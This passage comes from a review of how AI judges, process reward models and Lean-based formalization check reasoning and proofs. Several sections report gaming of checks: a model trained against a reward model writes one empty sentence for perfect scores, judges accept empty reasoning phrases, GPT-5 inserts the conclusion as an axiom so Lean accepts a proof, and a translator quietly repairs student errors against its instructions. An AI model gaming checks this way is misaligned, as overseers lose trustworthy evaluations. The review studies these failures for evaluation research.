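| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 86.0 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 23.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 10.0 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that fluency drives the judges' decisions, though "coherence" would be a better word, since each inserted sentence is fluent but unrelated to the question. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected almost every answer, right or wrong, when the reasoning began with irrelevant facts.

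The truth of those facts mattered less, and its effect was not always in the expected direction. Making all four opening sentences false lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate by another 13 points but raised GPT-4o's by 5. GPT-4o's acceptance rate was 13.4% when only one of the four sentences was false, lower than when all four were.

The judges seem to have treated disordered reasoning as a sign of an unreliable writer. They don't seem to have judged by plausibility, because a fact about the Earth's orbit doesn't make an answer about a song less believable. Disordered reasoning is a sensible clue when a judge can't otherwise tell whether an answer is correct, but the stronger judges gave it far too much weight. The task was to assess the answer, not the reasoning, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether these models would detect a non sequitur if asked to look for one.

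These judges gave their verdicts without reasoning in writing first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that a judge that reasons first is more consistent when tested with long-winded answers meant to sway it, scoring 83.48 against 73.86 for one that does not. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges can mark an answer correct when it is only an empty phrase announcing some reasoning, though additional training data greatly reduced the problem. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, cite evidence that judges often conflate separate qualities such as fluency and relevance, which may partly explain these weaknesses.

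### Process reward models and wording

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a piece of reasoning. Developers use these scores to choose between solutions and to train other models, so a process reward model's preference for text that sounds reasoned could spread to the models trained on its scores.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two such models in *Reward Under Attack*, one from Skywork and one from the Qwen family, each with 7 billion parameters. They made changes that should not affect the score, such as rephrasing a step or making it wordier. They also made changes that should lower it, such as pairing the solution with an unrelated question, changing the numbers in the question, or adding an unfounded assumption.

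Rewording usually changed the scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The damaging changes lowered scores unevenly, and many corrupted solutions still scored high. Tiwari and colleagues' summary table contradicts their text about which model misses which kind of damage, so only the general pattern is safe to use.

This experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that process reward models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. The reworded steps were about as fluent as the originals, so their stable scores show only that the choice of words had little effect. Some of the changes meant to damage the reasoning may also have been harmless. For example, one change added the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, but a calculation that never uses this assumption remains valid.

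Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained a small language model to write solutions that a smaller Skywork model would score highly. Its average score on new problems rose from 0.246 to 0.641. When they reworded the new solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from wording. On the training problems, no more than about 4% of the answers were correct. Even if rewording ordinary solutions doesn't change a process reward model's scores, a model trained to raise those scores can still learn wording that raises them.

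With the Qwen model as the scorer, the model in training ended up writing only one sentence, which promised to solve the problem step by step, and it received perfect scores. The scores were in a narrow sense correct, because a sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no mathematical error. But a scorer that only looks for wrong steps will rate a response with no reasoning as highly as one with good reasoning.

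Larger changes in layout matter even without such training. *EST-PRM* (2026) describes tests that add redundant steps or reorder independent steps. Both changes shifted the scores even though neither affects correctness, and different models had different weaknesses. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that reward models respond more to whether a solution is internally consistent than to whether it answers the question. This is a serious flaw for grading answers but less of a problem for finding non sequiturs, because consistency between steps is closer to validity than plausibility is.

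### Scoring the search for the first error

Chujie Zheng and colleagues published ProcessBench in 2024. It is the standard test of whether a model can find the first error in a solution. It uses model-written solutions to mathematics problems, in which people marked the first wrong step, so it avoids the artificiality of planted errors.

The score combines two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and the other is the share of correct solutions that it passes. ProcessBench takes their harmonic mean and calls it F1, although it does not use precision and recall. A judge that is right on 60% of flawed and 90% of correct solutions scores

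2 × 60 × 90 / (60 + 90) = 72

A judge that passes everything gets 0% and 100%, so its score is 0.

On Mittal and Arike's whole solutions, o4-mini located 68.0% of planted errors and passed 59.6% of originals, which would give a score of about 64 on the same formula.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares many judges on ProcessBench. The table shows four of them, with separate accuracies for the hardest of ProcessBench's four problem sets.

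| Judge | Hardest set, flawed solutions | Hardest set, correct solutions | Hardest set, F1 | Average F1, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 74.8 | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| GPRM-14B | 72.5 | 78.3 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.7 | 68.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 90.5 | 43.0 | 58.0 |

GPRM-14B, published in November 2026, had the highest average score among the process reward models. But o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored much higher without special training for the task. Zhang and colleagues included no frontier models from 2025 or 2026, and current ones would presumably score higher than o1-mini.

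Llama 3.3 70B failed mainly by missing errors. On the hardest problems, it passed 90.5% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 28.2% of the flawed ones. This could be because it accepts whatever looks like competent mathematics, or because it can't follow mathematics this hard. Its F1 of 82.9 on grade-school problems favors the second explanation, because flawed solutions to easy problems look competent too.

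*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) lists cases where reasoning models used as judges lost points because they gave the verdict in the wrong format, solved the problem again instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they reached the output limit.

Planted errors seem useful for training. After a first stage of training on solutions with inserted mistakes, Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 72.3 on the naturally occurring mistakes in ProcessBench. But human labels still help, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 for a model trained on automatically estimated step labels.

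### Where an error arises and where it shows

A mistake may not become obvious until several steps later. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of reasoning about a boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 correctly describe how the immune system is involved. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. A checker that worked forward one step at a time flagged step 5, but the researchers had planted the error in step 2. The paper doesn't explain how the claim in step 2 leads to the wrong substance, so step 5 may contain a mistake of its own.

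Their method, PRO, looks both ways:

1. Ask whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it.
2. Ask whether it supports the next step.
3. If it passes the check in step 1 but fails the one in step 2, split that part of the reasoning into smaller steps and check again.
4. List up to five steps where the error may have begun, rewrite each one, and see whether the inconsistency disappears.
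5. Use the results to choose the most likely origin.

Looking ahead to later steps helps real checkers because they miss faults that become easier to see in their consequences. A perfect forward checker would not need to look ahead, because it would immediately reject the step that introduces an error as false or unsupported.

PRO's improvement over the forward checker was modest on ProcessBench's grade-school problems. The reported percentages imply that, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, PRO located 159 of 207 errors and the forward checker located 147. But PRO also wrongly flagged 18 of the 193 correct solutions, while the forward checker wrongly flagged 5. With Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods located the same number of errors.

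PRO did better on a structured arithmetic task in which Wang and colleagues could vary the length of the reasoning. With Llama 3.3 70B, the forward checker's score fell from 99.4 at the shortest length to 46.6 at the longest, while PRO's fell from 98.4 to 56.5.

On medical reasoning, PRO located more of the planted errors than the forward checker with each of the four models tested, but it also accepted fewer correct chains. With Llama 3.3 70B, it found 27.1% of the errors, compared with 12.4% for the forward checker, and its acceptance rate for correct chains was less than two percentage points lower. No method found more than 45% of the errors with any model. These planted errors were much harder to find than those in Mittal and Arike's mathematics. A medical claim can be plausible in general but unsupported in the case at hand, and often no calculation can reveal the problem.

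Zhang and colleagues also found that their checker identified the wrong step in 37.6% of cases when it was not given later steps, compared with 15.7% when it was. They attribute much of the improvement to exploratory steps that look like mistakes until the solution uses them.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) told models that their answer was wrong and asked them to find the first error in their reasoning. The models did this more reliably when they had written their reasoning as separate, complete thoughts than as continuous text. The advantage was greater for larger models.

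### False alarms that spread

A checker's mistakes can spread just as the errors it looks for can. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) present ReasonDiag, a tool that links each sentence of a model's reasoning to the earlier sentences it depends on. It checks facts with a web search and inferences with a logic program, then shows users how errors might carry forward. They tested it on 13 long pieces of reasoning with naturally occurring errors and 1,171 checkable sentences in total.

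ReasonDiag found more of the errors than GPT-5 with a simple prompt (recall of 0.801 against 0.658), but a smaller share of its flags were correct (precision of 0.306 against 0.432). Of its false positives, 44.48% were sentences flagged only because of an earlier flag.

In one case, the reasoning correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers, which are sums of the form 1 + 2 + ... + n. For example, 3 + 4 + 5 is 12, which is 15 (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) minus 3 (1 + 2). But the web search found a related claim that wasn't equivalent, and ReasonDiag treated it as a refutation. This mistake led it to flag 18 sentences in a row.

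The count of 18 flags makes this reasoning look badly flawed, although a person could trace them all to one statement and show with a little arithmetic that it is correct. ProcessBench avoids counting repeated flags by asking only for the first error, but a judge that wrongly rejects an early step is still marked wrong for the whole solution.

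## Formal translation and machine checking of arguments

Wording can sway a language model that judges arguments, and the model may fill in a missing step without reporting it. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs in a logical language, avoids both problems because it works only with formulas. Checking an ordinary argument this way requires first rewriting it as formulas. This step is called formal translation, or autoformalization, and researchers now usually use a language model to do it.

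### What a prover checks

In first-order logic, a common language for this purpose, the invalid argument about whales becomes:

- Premise: for every x, if x is a whale, then x breathes air.
- Premise: for every x, if x is a mammal, then x breathes air.
- Conclusion: for every x, if x is a whale, then x is a mammal.

The prover adds the denial of the conclusion to the premises and searches for a contradiction. A contradiction would mean that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. There is none here, because both premises are true and the conclusion is false in an imaginary world containing only a whale that breathes air and isn't a mammal. The formulas contain no information about real whales, so the conclusion's believability doesn't affect the result.

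A failed search for a proof is weaker evidence that an argument is invalid than a counterexample like this one. Some searches never end, so provers stop at a time limit without a verdict. Proof assistants such as Lean, the language used for the proof code that came with many of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, mainly check proofs that a person or a model has written. If a model doesn't write a proof that the assistant accepts, the argument may be invalid, or the model may have missed the proof.

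A successful proof shows that the translated conclusion follows from the translated premises. The premises may still be false, and the formulas may not capture the text's meaning.

### Checking proofs step by step

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, built a checker of this kind for model-written proofs. Their benchmark has 900 puzzles, each with a list of facts and rules and a conclusion that follows from them in 2 to 19 different ways. A typical rule is that a research team with a government grant completes its study of drought-resistant wheat. Models have to write as many separate proofs as they can and name the facts, rules and earlier steps that each step uses. The checker then works as follows:

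1. A language model separates the proofs and their steps, and spells out references such as "from the previous step".
2. It translates each step for Prover9, an automatic prover. The premises that the step cites become the assumptions, and the step's conclusion becomes the goal.
3. Prover9 tries to derive the goal from those assumptions alone.
4. Prover9 also tries to derive the final conclusion from all the puzzle premises that the proof cited.
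5. If a check fails, a language model classifies the error, for example as a misread rule or a missing premise.

Under Rule 5 of one puzzle, if "operational" and "dispensers" are both true, so is "controlled" (Wu and colleagues' abbreviations for three statements). The model QwQ-32B derived "operational", cited a fact for "dispensers", and concluded "controlled" without citing Rule 5. Prover9 rejected the step because the two assumptions it received don't imply the conclusion without that rule, but the model judges accepted the step.

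Wu and colleagues conclude that judges fill gaps and care more about whether a step is plausible than whether it follows. But "controlled" does follow from the puzzle as a whole, because the puzzle includes Rule 5. The fault was that the step didn't cite that rule. A reader who may use anything in the text would accept the step, but one who checks only the cited premises would not. A harder test would delete Rule 5 and ask the judges again. Any judge that still accepted the step would be relying on an unstated premise.

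A judge also rejected a valid step of the form "A or B; if A, then not C; if B, then not C; so not C". Wu and colleagues suggest that judges have trouble when one step combines several inferences.

They compared each method's verdicts with those of human experts.

| Method | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.25% | 71.46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.11% | 83.91% |
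| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking as judge | 87.19% | 83.59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as translator, with Prover9 | 97.57% | 94.85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, with Prover9 | 98.80% | 95.22% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was used both as a judge and as the translator in the Prover9 method. It did far better when it only had to translate, even though the judges had reference answers and the Prover9 method did not use them.

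However, these puzzles suit the prover better than everyday arguments do. Wu and colleagues generated them from formulas, using seven basic argument forms, and then had a model turn the formulas into English. They also gave the model that translated the English back into symbols examples that matched English sentences with the original formulas. It therefore seldom had to choose its own symbols, as it would with everyday arguments, which have no such examples. The four human experts were also co-authors of the paper, and probably applied the same strict standard for citations as the checker.

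Wu and colleagues then used the checker to grade models from 2025. On average, it accepted 90.1% of the proofs by Gemini 3 Pro, 50.8% of those by o3 and 9.7% of those by GPT-5.1. The most common faults were conclusions that did not follow and premises that were missing. A single missing citation fails a proof, so the figures reflect careless referencing as well as bad reasoning.

### How a wrong translation changes the verdict

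Suppose a translator reverses the second premise about whales to "for every x, if x breathes air, then x is a mammal". The conclusion now follows from the translated premises, so the prover accepts the argument even though the original is a non sequitur.

*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that a solver treats "like" and "likes" as two unrelated relations. A valid argument can therefore fail the check if its translation uses both. For example, in "Ana likes jazz, all people who like jazz dance, so Ana dances", if the translator uses "likes" in the first premise and "like" in the second, the solver can't derive that Ana dances.

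FregeLogic, Akinfaderin and Diallo's entry in SemEval's syllogism competition, used a language model to translate each syllogism for Z3, a solver. At first, about 22% of the attempts produced nothing Z3 could use. Akinfaderin and Diallo then required structured output, so the model had to fill in a fixed form with the three terms and the type of each statement. This cut the failures to nearly zero.

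A completed translation can still be wrong. In one argument, the model translated the premise "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as saying that no humans are made of glass, when it means that all humans are. In another, the phrase "belong to the class of birds" led the model to treat "class of birds" and "birds" as different terms.

Used alone, Z3 accepted 52.2% of the valid syllogisms and 2.4% of the invalid ones. There were 480 of each, so about 96% of the arguments it accepted were valid, but only about 67% of those it rejected were invalid. This is a problem for detecting non sequiturs, which relies on rejections to identify faulty arguments.

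FregeLogic used Z3 only when its five model classifiers split three to two, which happened on 76 of the 960 syllogisms. Z3 overturned the majority 30 times, 19 times correctly and 11 times wrongly. In all 11 mistakes, it rejected a valid argument. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%, but fell to 91.7% when Z3 could also overturn four-to-one majorities.

The gain is eight syllogisms, and Akinfaderin and Diallo chose their method using the same data. A better translator might also have made the classifiers unnecessary. Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash translate the competition's test syllogisms to check against their table of valid forms, and got every one right.

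### Translations that repair the argument

A system that keeps revising its translation until a program accepts it tends to make the opposite kind of error. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean. Experts compared each step with its translation and found that 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) were translated unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%).

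In 12 cases, the tool had corrected a small mistake, such as a missing transpose (a matrix with its rows and columns exchanged) that left two matrices the wrong sizes to multiply. Lean rejected the statement as written, so the model changed it until Lean accepted it, despite an instruction to preserve the student's errors. Lean then checked the corrected step instead of the student's, which makes this kind of checker least reliable on the incorrect steps it is supposed to catch.

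Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models distort translations so that Lean will accept a proof. They gave the 2025 models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems written in English. The researchers found no systematic distortion when a model wrote the translation and the proof together. The models usually reported that they could not prove the conclusion, even when a prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

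The result changed when the models had to translate first and then prove the conclusion without altering the translation. In 107 cases over 909 runs, GPT-5 added an axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. Kim and colleagues set aside two cases with faulty problems. In 59 of the remaining 105, the added axiom was the conclusion itself.

In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs an unstated rule linking victory in a place to victory at the event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully but added the conclusion as an axiom, although it then reported its answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it meant the same as the conclusion.

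Lean accepted both proofs. Writing out the missing rule would have been a better repair, because a critic could then question it. Comparing the code before and after the proof stage reveals GPT-5's addition but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, which was there from the start.

### How often translations are wrong

A translation can also be true and easy to prove but differ in meaning from the original claim. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set has a highest value. If the translator swaps "there is" and "for every", the theorem becomes "for every point, there is a point where the function is at least as high". This is true of any function, because the second point can be the same as the first.

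*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured such errors by having models translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean can confirm that a translation is well formed, or "compiles", but not that it means the same as the textbook statement. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that compiled, and a majority of human reviewers judged 54 of them unfaithful.

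One of these errors came from a convention in Lean's library. The original statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The library defines the "inverse" of any non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions but does not contain the identity.

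Giving the agent Lean's error messages increased the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points on average, but 22.1 of those points came from translations that failed the researchers' test of faithfulness.

The gold labels used to score translators contain errors too. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked two popular datasets by hand. People wrote the translations in FOLIO, and GPT-4 wrote those in MALLS.

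| Study | Translations | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Correct steps in student proofs | 2% |
| Guo and colleagues | Incorrect steps in student proofs | 19% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 agent, compiling statements | At least 27% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, compiling statements | At least 0.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, compiling statements | At least 1.4% |
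| Brunello and colleagues | FOLIO gold labels | 42.5% |
| Brunello and colleagues | MALLS gold labels | 42% |

Some of the errors in the gold labels were typing mistakes, such as unmatched parentheses, but most misstated the meaning. The errors made models look worse than they were. Gemma 4 31B matched 50.9% of the original FOLIO translations and 74.2% of the corrected ones.

The low figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are encouraging, but they come from a review by other models and Opus 5.5 itself, and they cover only translations that a first judge had rejected. The translations were also of textbook mathematics, where Lean's library defines most terms. There is no such library for an argument about a drug trial or an election, so the translator must define the terms as well as write the formulas.

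Small translation error rates add up over a whole argument. If a translator has an independent 5% chance of getting each sentence wrong, the translation of an argument with five premises and a conclusion has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of containing at least one error.

Some sentences have no single correct translation. Brunello and colleagues found that 17.8% of the FOLIO sentences and 51% of the MALLS sentences had several defensible readings that were not logically equivalent. A separate survey, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), adds that the best vocabulary depends on the rest of the argument. A translation of "Every student passed some exam" can use one symbol for "passed some exam", unless a later premise mentions a particular exam or a grade.

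The survey also warns against testing translators only by whether the solver reaches the right verdict, since wrong formulas can lead to the right verdict by luck. For example, DeepSeek-R1's answer about the Olympics was correct.

### Ways to check a translation

LeanSide translates its Lean code back into English and shows the result beside the student's own words, but the student still has to notice any differences. The model that does this translation doesn't receive the student's proof, so it can't hide a discrepancy by copying the original.

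The survey by Brunello and colleagues describes automated ways to check a translation. One translates the formula into English and back into logic, then uses a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. This can miss an error if the wrong formula comes back unchanged. In Kim and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and translating that formula into English and back could easily produce the same formula. A person or model must still compare the English with the original sentence, and the model judge in that study missed the change.

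Another method translates a sentence into logic twice and checks whether the two translations are equivalent. If they aren't, a solver finds a situation in which one is true and the other false, and a model is used to select the translation that fits the sentence. For the sentence about exams, the situation might be two students who each passed a different exam. This can work well when the translations differ, but if two models make the same mistake, their translations will be equivalent and the check will miss it.

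Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. This rule agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations by another system. It rarely accepted a bad translation but rejected some good ones.

A judge's rejections, like a fallacy detector's flags, become less reliable when errors are rare. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and misses 10% of bad ones, about 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of translations are bad, but only about 8% when 1% are. Zhang and colleagues saw this with the two newest models. A further review attributed only 4 of GPT-5.2's 54 rejections to translation errors.

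Models can still help people decide what to review. Gemma 4 31B wrongly flagged only about 3% of the correct FOLIO translations. Brunello and colleagues estimate that if reviewers started with the items a model flagged, they could make 90% of the dataset correct after checking about a fifth of it, compared with over three quarters without such help.

### Proofs about fallacy labels

*ForEx* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to check a model's explanation of why a statement is fallacious, not the original argument. The 107 statements came from LOGIC-Climate, a dataset of fallacies in climate news. Fifteen model configurations gave each statement up to three fallacy labels and explained them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then repaired the Lean version of each explanation, up to four times, until it compiled.

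One statement was that very strange things are happening on Earth. A model might call this a faulty generalization, and the Lean version of its explanation would contain:

- A rule: any claim that is unspecific, rests on vague evidence and reaches a sweeping conclusion is a faulty generalization.
- Three assumptions: this claim is unspecific, its evidence is vague, and its conclusion is sweeping.
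- The conclusion: the claim is a faulty generalization.

The conclusion follows, but the model supplied both the rule and the assumptions. Replacing "faulty generalization" with "ad hominem" throughout would produce an equally good proof. Huang and colleagues state this limit clearly. A pass means only that the translated explanation follows from its encoded premises. The original argument may still be invalid, and the explanation may describe it incorrectly.

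The high pass rate is therefore unsurprising. Depending on the model, 89.5% to 97.6% of the labels came with an explanation that passed, but only about 18% to 23% both passed and matched a human label. The second range understates the models' performance, because most statements had only one human label and the models could give three. GPT-5 gave 290 labels, of which 52 passed and matched, so it may have matched a human label on nearly half of the 107 statements.

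Huang and colleagues tentatively suggest that many of the other labels are plausible alternative readings, and some probably are. For example, all 15 configurations found a faulty generalization in a sentence that claimed "much of the world" had cleaned up its worst pollutants but cited figures for the United States. The human label was ad hominem, which makes little sense without the surrounding text. But that judgment comes from reading the sentence, and the Lean proof provides no further support for it.

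### Fallacies that resist translation

Lalwani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic*, translated arguments into first-order logic and used a solver to check their validity. They report an F1 of 78% on LOGIC and 80% on LOGIC-Climate. LOGIC contains only fallacies, so the valid examples presumably came from another source. Differences between the sources may account for some of the score.

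Many informal fallacies have a fault that a test of validity can't detect, however good the translation is.

| Fallacy | Result of a faithful translation | What the prover can't assess |
|---|---|---|
| Begging the question | Valid, because a premise repeats the conclusion | Whether the premise gives a doubter any reason |
| False dilemma | Valid: "A or B, not A, so B" | Whether there are other options |
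| Straw man | Often valid | What the opponent really believes |
| Hasty generalization | Invalid, like every generalization from a sample | Whether the sample is large and fair enough |
| Ad hominem | Usually invalid, like many fair doubts about a source | Whether the personal fact matters to the claim |

The first three can pass although they are fallacious. The last two fail, but so do good arguments of the same kind, such as the one about black ravens. Adding the premise that the whole population resembles the sample would make a generalization valid, but the prover can't check whether that premise is true.

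Equivocation is also difficult because the translator must distinguish the two senses of a word before the prover can detect the fault. One argument in LOGIC-Climate is that there are no carbon emissions because carbon is a solid. Here "carbon" means the element in soot, but people who discuss carbon emissions usually mean carbon dioxide, a gas. The prover can detect that the premise about soot has no bearing on the gas only if the translator uses a different symbol for each sense.

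## Expert assessments of arguments written by models

A theorem prover can't decide whether a statute covers a case, and a person still has to confirm that a translated theorem matches the original. Experts therefore read many model-written arguments in full. This is slow, so researchers have tested whether model judges reach the same verdicts as experts. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics and law, where experts already mark written arguments in examinations.

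### Grading whole proofs

In March 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues had experts grade models' proofs for the US mathematical olympiad. Most leading models got less than 5% of the marks, usually because of flawed or unjustified steps. By July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models have since solved open research problems, so experts now often have to check proofs of results that are new to them.

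Newer grading schemes are meant to record what kind of fault a proof has. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours on university-level proofs, each working on problems from their own field. Their scale has six levels, from 0 to 1. A proof with a fundamental logical failure gets 0.25, while one that is merely poorly explained in places gets 0.9. Graders had to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it differed from the reference solution. Without that instruction, a grader could mark a valid argument as wrong because it was unfamiliar.

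*RMA* (2026) classified research-level proofs as correct, incorrect, or inconclusive, where "inconclusive" means that the proof has a gap that might be repairable. When several experts judged the same proof, it counted as correct or incorrect only if every expert gave that verdict, and as inconclusive otherwise. A proof in which every expert sees the same small gap therefore gets the same label as a proof that one expert accepts and another rejects. Publishing the individual verdicts would distinguish these cases.

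Experts disagree about proofs, though less than annotators disagree about fallacies. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts used a scale from 0 to 7 to grade 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a two-point difference four times as much as a one-point difference, was 0.76. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

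Ospanov and colleagues improved the models' grading by changing the procedure. A model first writes a justification for each of the eight possible grades. It then repeatedly rates how fair these justifications are, focusing on the grades with the best ratings so far and those it has rarely examined. This raised weighted kappa by 26.4% over the best earlier method. The procedure makes the model consider the case for a low grade, which it might never do if it simply gave the first grade it generated.

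Judging whether a proof is correct is easier than grading it. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which frontier models judged correctness well. But such models were too expensive for the large benchmark its researchers had planned, and the cheaper judges they tried were either inaccurate or clearly biased toward proofs by certain models. Such bias is particularly harmful in a benchmark that ranks models, because adding more proofs doesn't average it out.

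### Marking solutions by students and by models

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model judges are as good at marking human reasoning as they are at marking reasoning by other models. The researchers collected 224 exam answers by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems, and translated them into English. Seven fairly small models, playing the part of students, wrote another 224 answers to the same problems. Human experts scored both sets. Each model judge received the problem, a reference solution with a marking scheme, and the answer, and had to reason in writing before giving a score.

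| Judge | Students' answers, exact score | Models' answers, exact score | Students' answers, off by 2 points or more | Models' answers, off by 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second person marked 50 of the students' answers without seeing the first scores. The two markers gave the same score to 82% of the answers and never differed by two points or more, so the marking scheme was clear enough to apply consistently.

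All four judges did better on answers written by models, and these results are the relevant ones for checking model-written arguments. Even on these answers, Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more about one time in eight.

Many of these mistakes had causes other than a missed faulty inference. Mao and colleagues sorted 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more. In 26 cases, it penalized a mistake more or less heavily than the experts did, often because it gave credit for later steps that followed from an earlier error. In 18, the student had skipped steps or used a non-standard format. In the remaining 20, the model was too lenient about a gap in the logic.

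One of those 20 reaches a true conclusion by an invalid argument. The student had to find when a sequence is geometric, meaning that each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. The student worked out the first three terms, 1, 4 and 16, and concluded that the whole sequence continues in this way. Three terms can't establish that, because a sequence that begins 1, 4, 16 can continue in any way. The rule that defines this sequence does guarantee the pattern, but the student never used the rule to prove it. Gemini 3 Pro took off one point out of seven for this gap. The answer also contained an error in a sum, and Gemini 3 Pro gave it 10 out of 14 in total, while the experts gave it 5.

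In another case, the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, gave full marks to an answer that the experts scored 9 out of 14, and it was arguably right about the logic. The student had found that one side of a triangle is 3, that the opposite angle is 60 degrees, and that the other two sides add up to 6. The student then concluded "by the Law of Cosines" that all three sides are 3, without showing the algebra. The conclusion does follow. If the other sides are *a* and *c*, the law gives 9 = (*a* + *c*)² − 3*ac* = 36 − 3*ac*, so *ac* is 9, and two numbers with a sum of 6 and a product of 9 must both be 3. The experts gave a lower score because the marking scheme also rewards written justification. A judge's score can therefore differ from the experts' and still be a reasonable assessment of whether the conclusion follows.

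### What rewriting the solutions showed

Mao and colleagues tested whether the judges had trouble with students' answers because these are messier than models' answers. They took 72 answers that Gemini 3 Pro had scored at least two points too high or too low, rewrote each one in a standard format while trying to keep its reasoning unchanged, and had Gemini mark it again. Gemini's scores were still off by two points or more for 64 of the 72 answers (88.9%) and exactly right for only two.

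This is good evidence that untidy presentation was not the main cause of these mistakes. The effect of style may be even smaller than the eight improvements suggest, since a judge's scores can vary between attempts and some of the eight might have improved without rewriting.

However, the test covers only answers that the judge had misjudged. The opposite test would take model-written answers that the judge marked correctly, rewrite them in the style of a hurried student, and see whether the judge's scores got worse. Rewriting can also accidentally change an argument. If a rewrite filled in a missing step, the judge would have marked a better answer than the experts saw, and a high score would have been fair.

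Mao and colleagues' experiment is evidence against the explanation that wording misleads the judges. The judges may still go by plausibility, since a wrong step can be believable in any style. Mao and colleagues describe the judge as permissive when an answer seems to be on the right track or ends correctly, which is close to judging by plausibility.

They suggest instead that human errors are harder for models to anticipate. For each step in a faulty passage, they measured the probability a small Qwen model gave to the most expected token in that step. The average was 0.11 for students' errors and 0.33 for models' errors. But this compares only group averages, and the two groups differ in many other ways. The explanation would be more convincing if, among the students' answers, judges most often got the most surprising ones wrong.

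Better instructions did not help much. When Mao and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to verify the answer before scoring it, the share of scores off by two or more points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. When given two marked answers to the same problem as examples, the judge still gave the exact score less than 40% of the time.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In benchmarks, experts have plenty of time to assess a few hundred arguments. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI gave mathematicians far more to read when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

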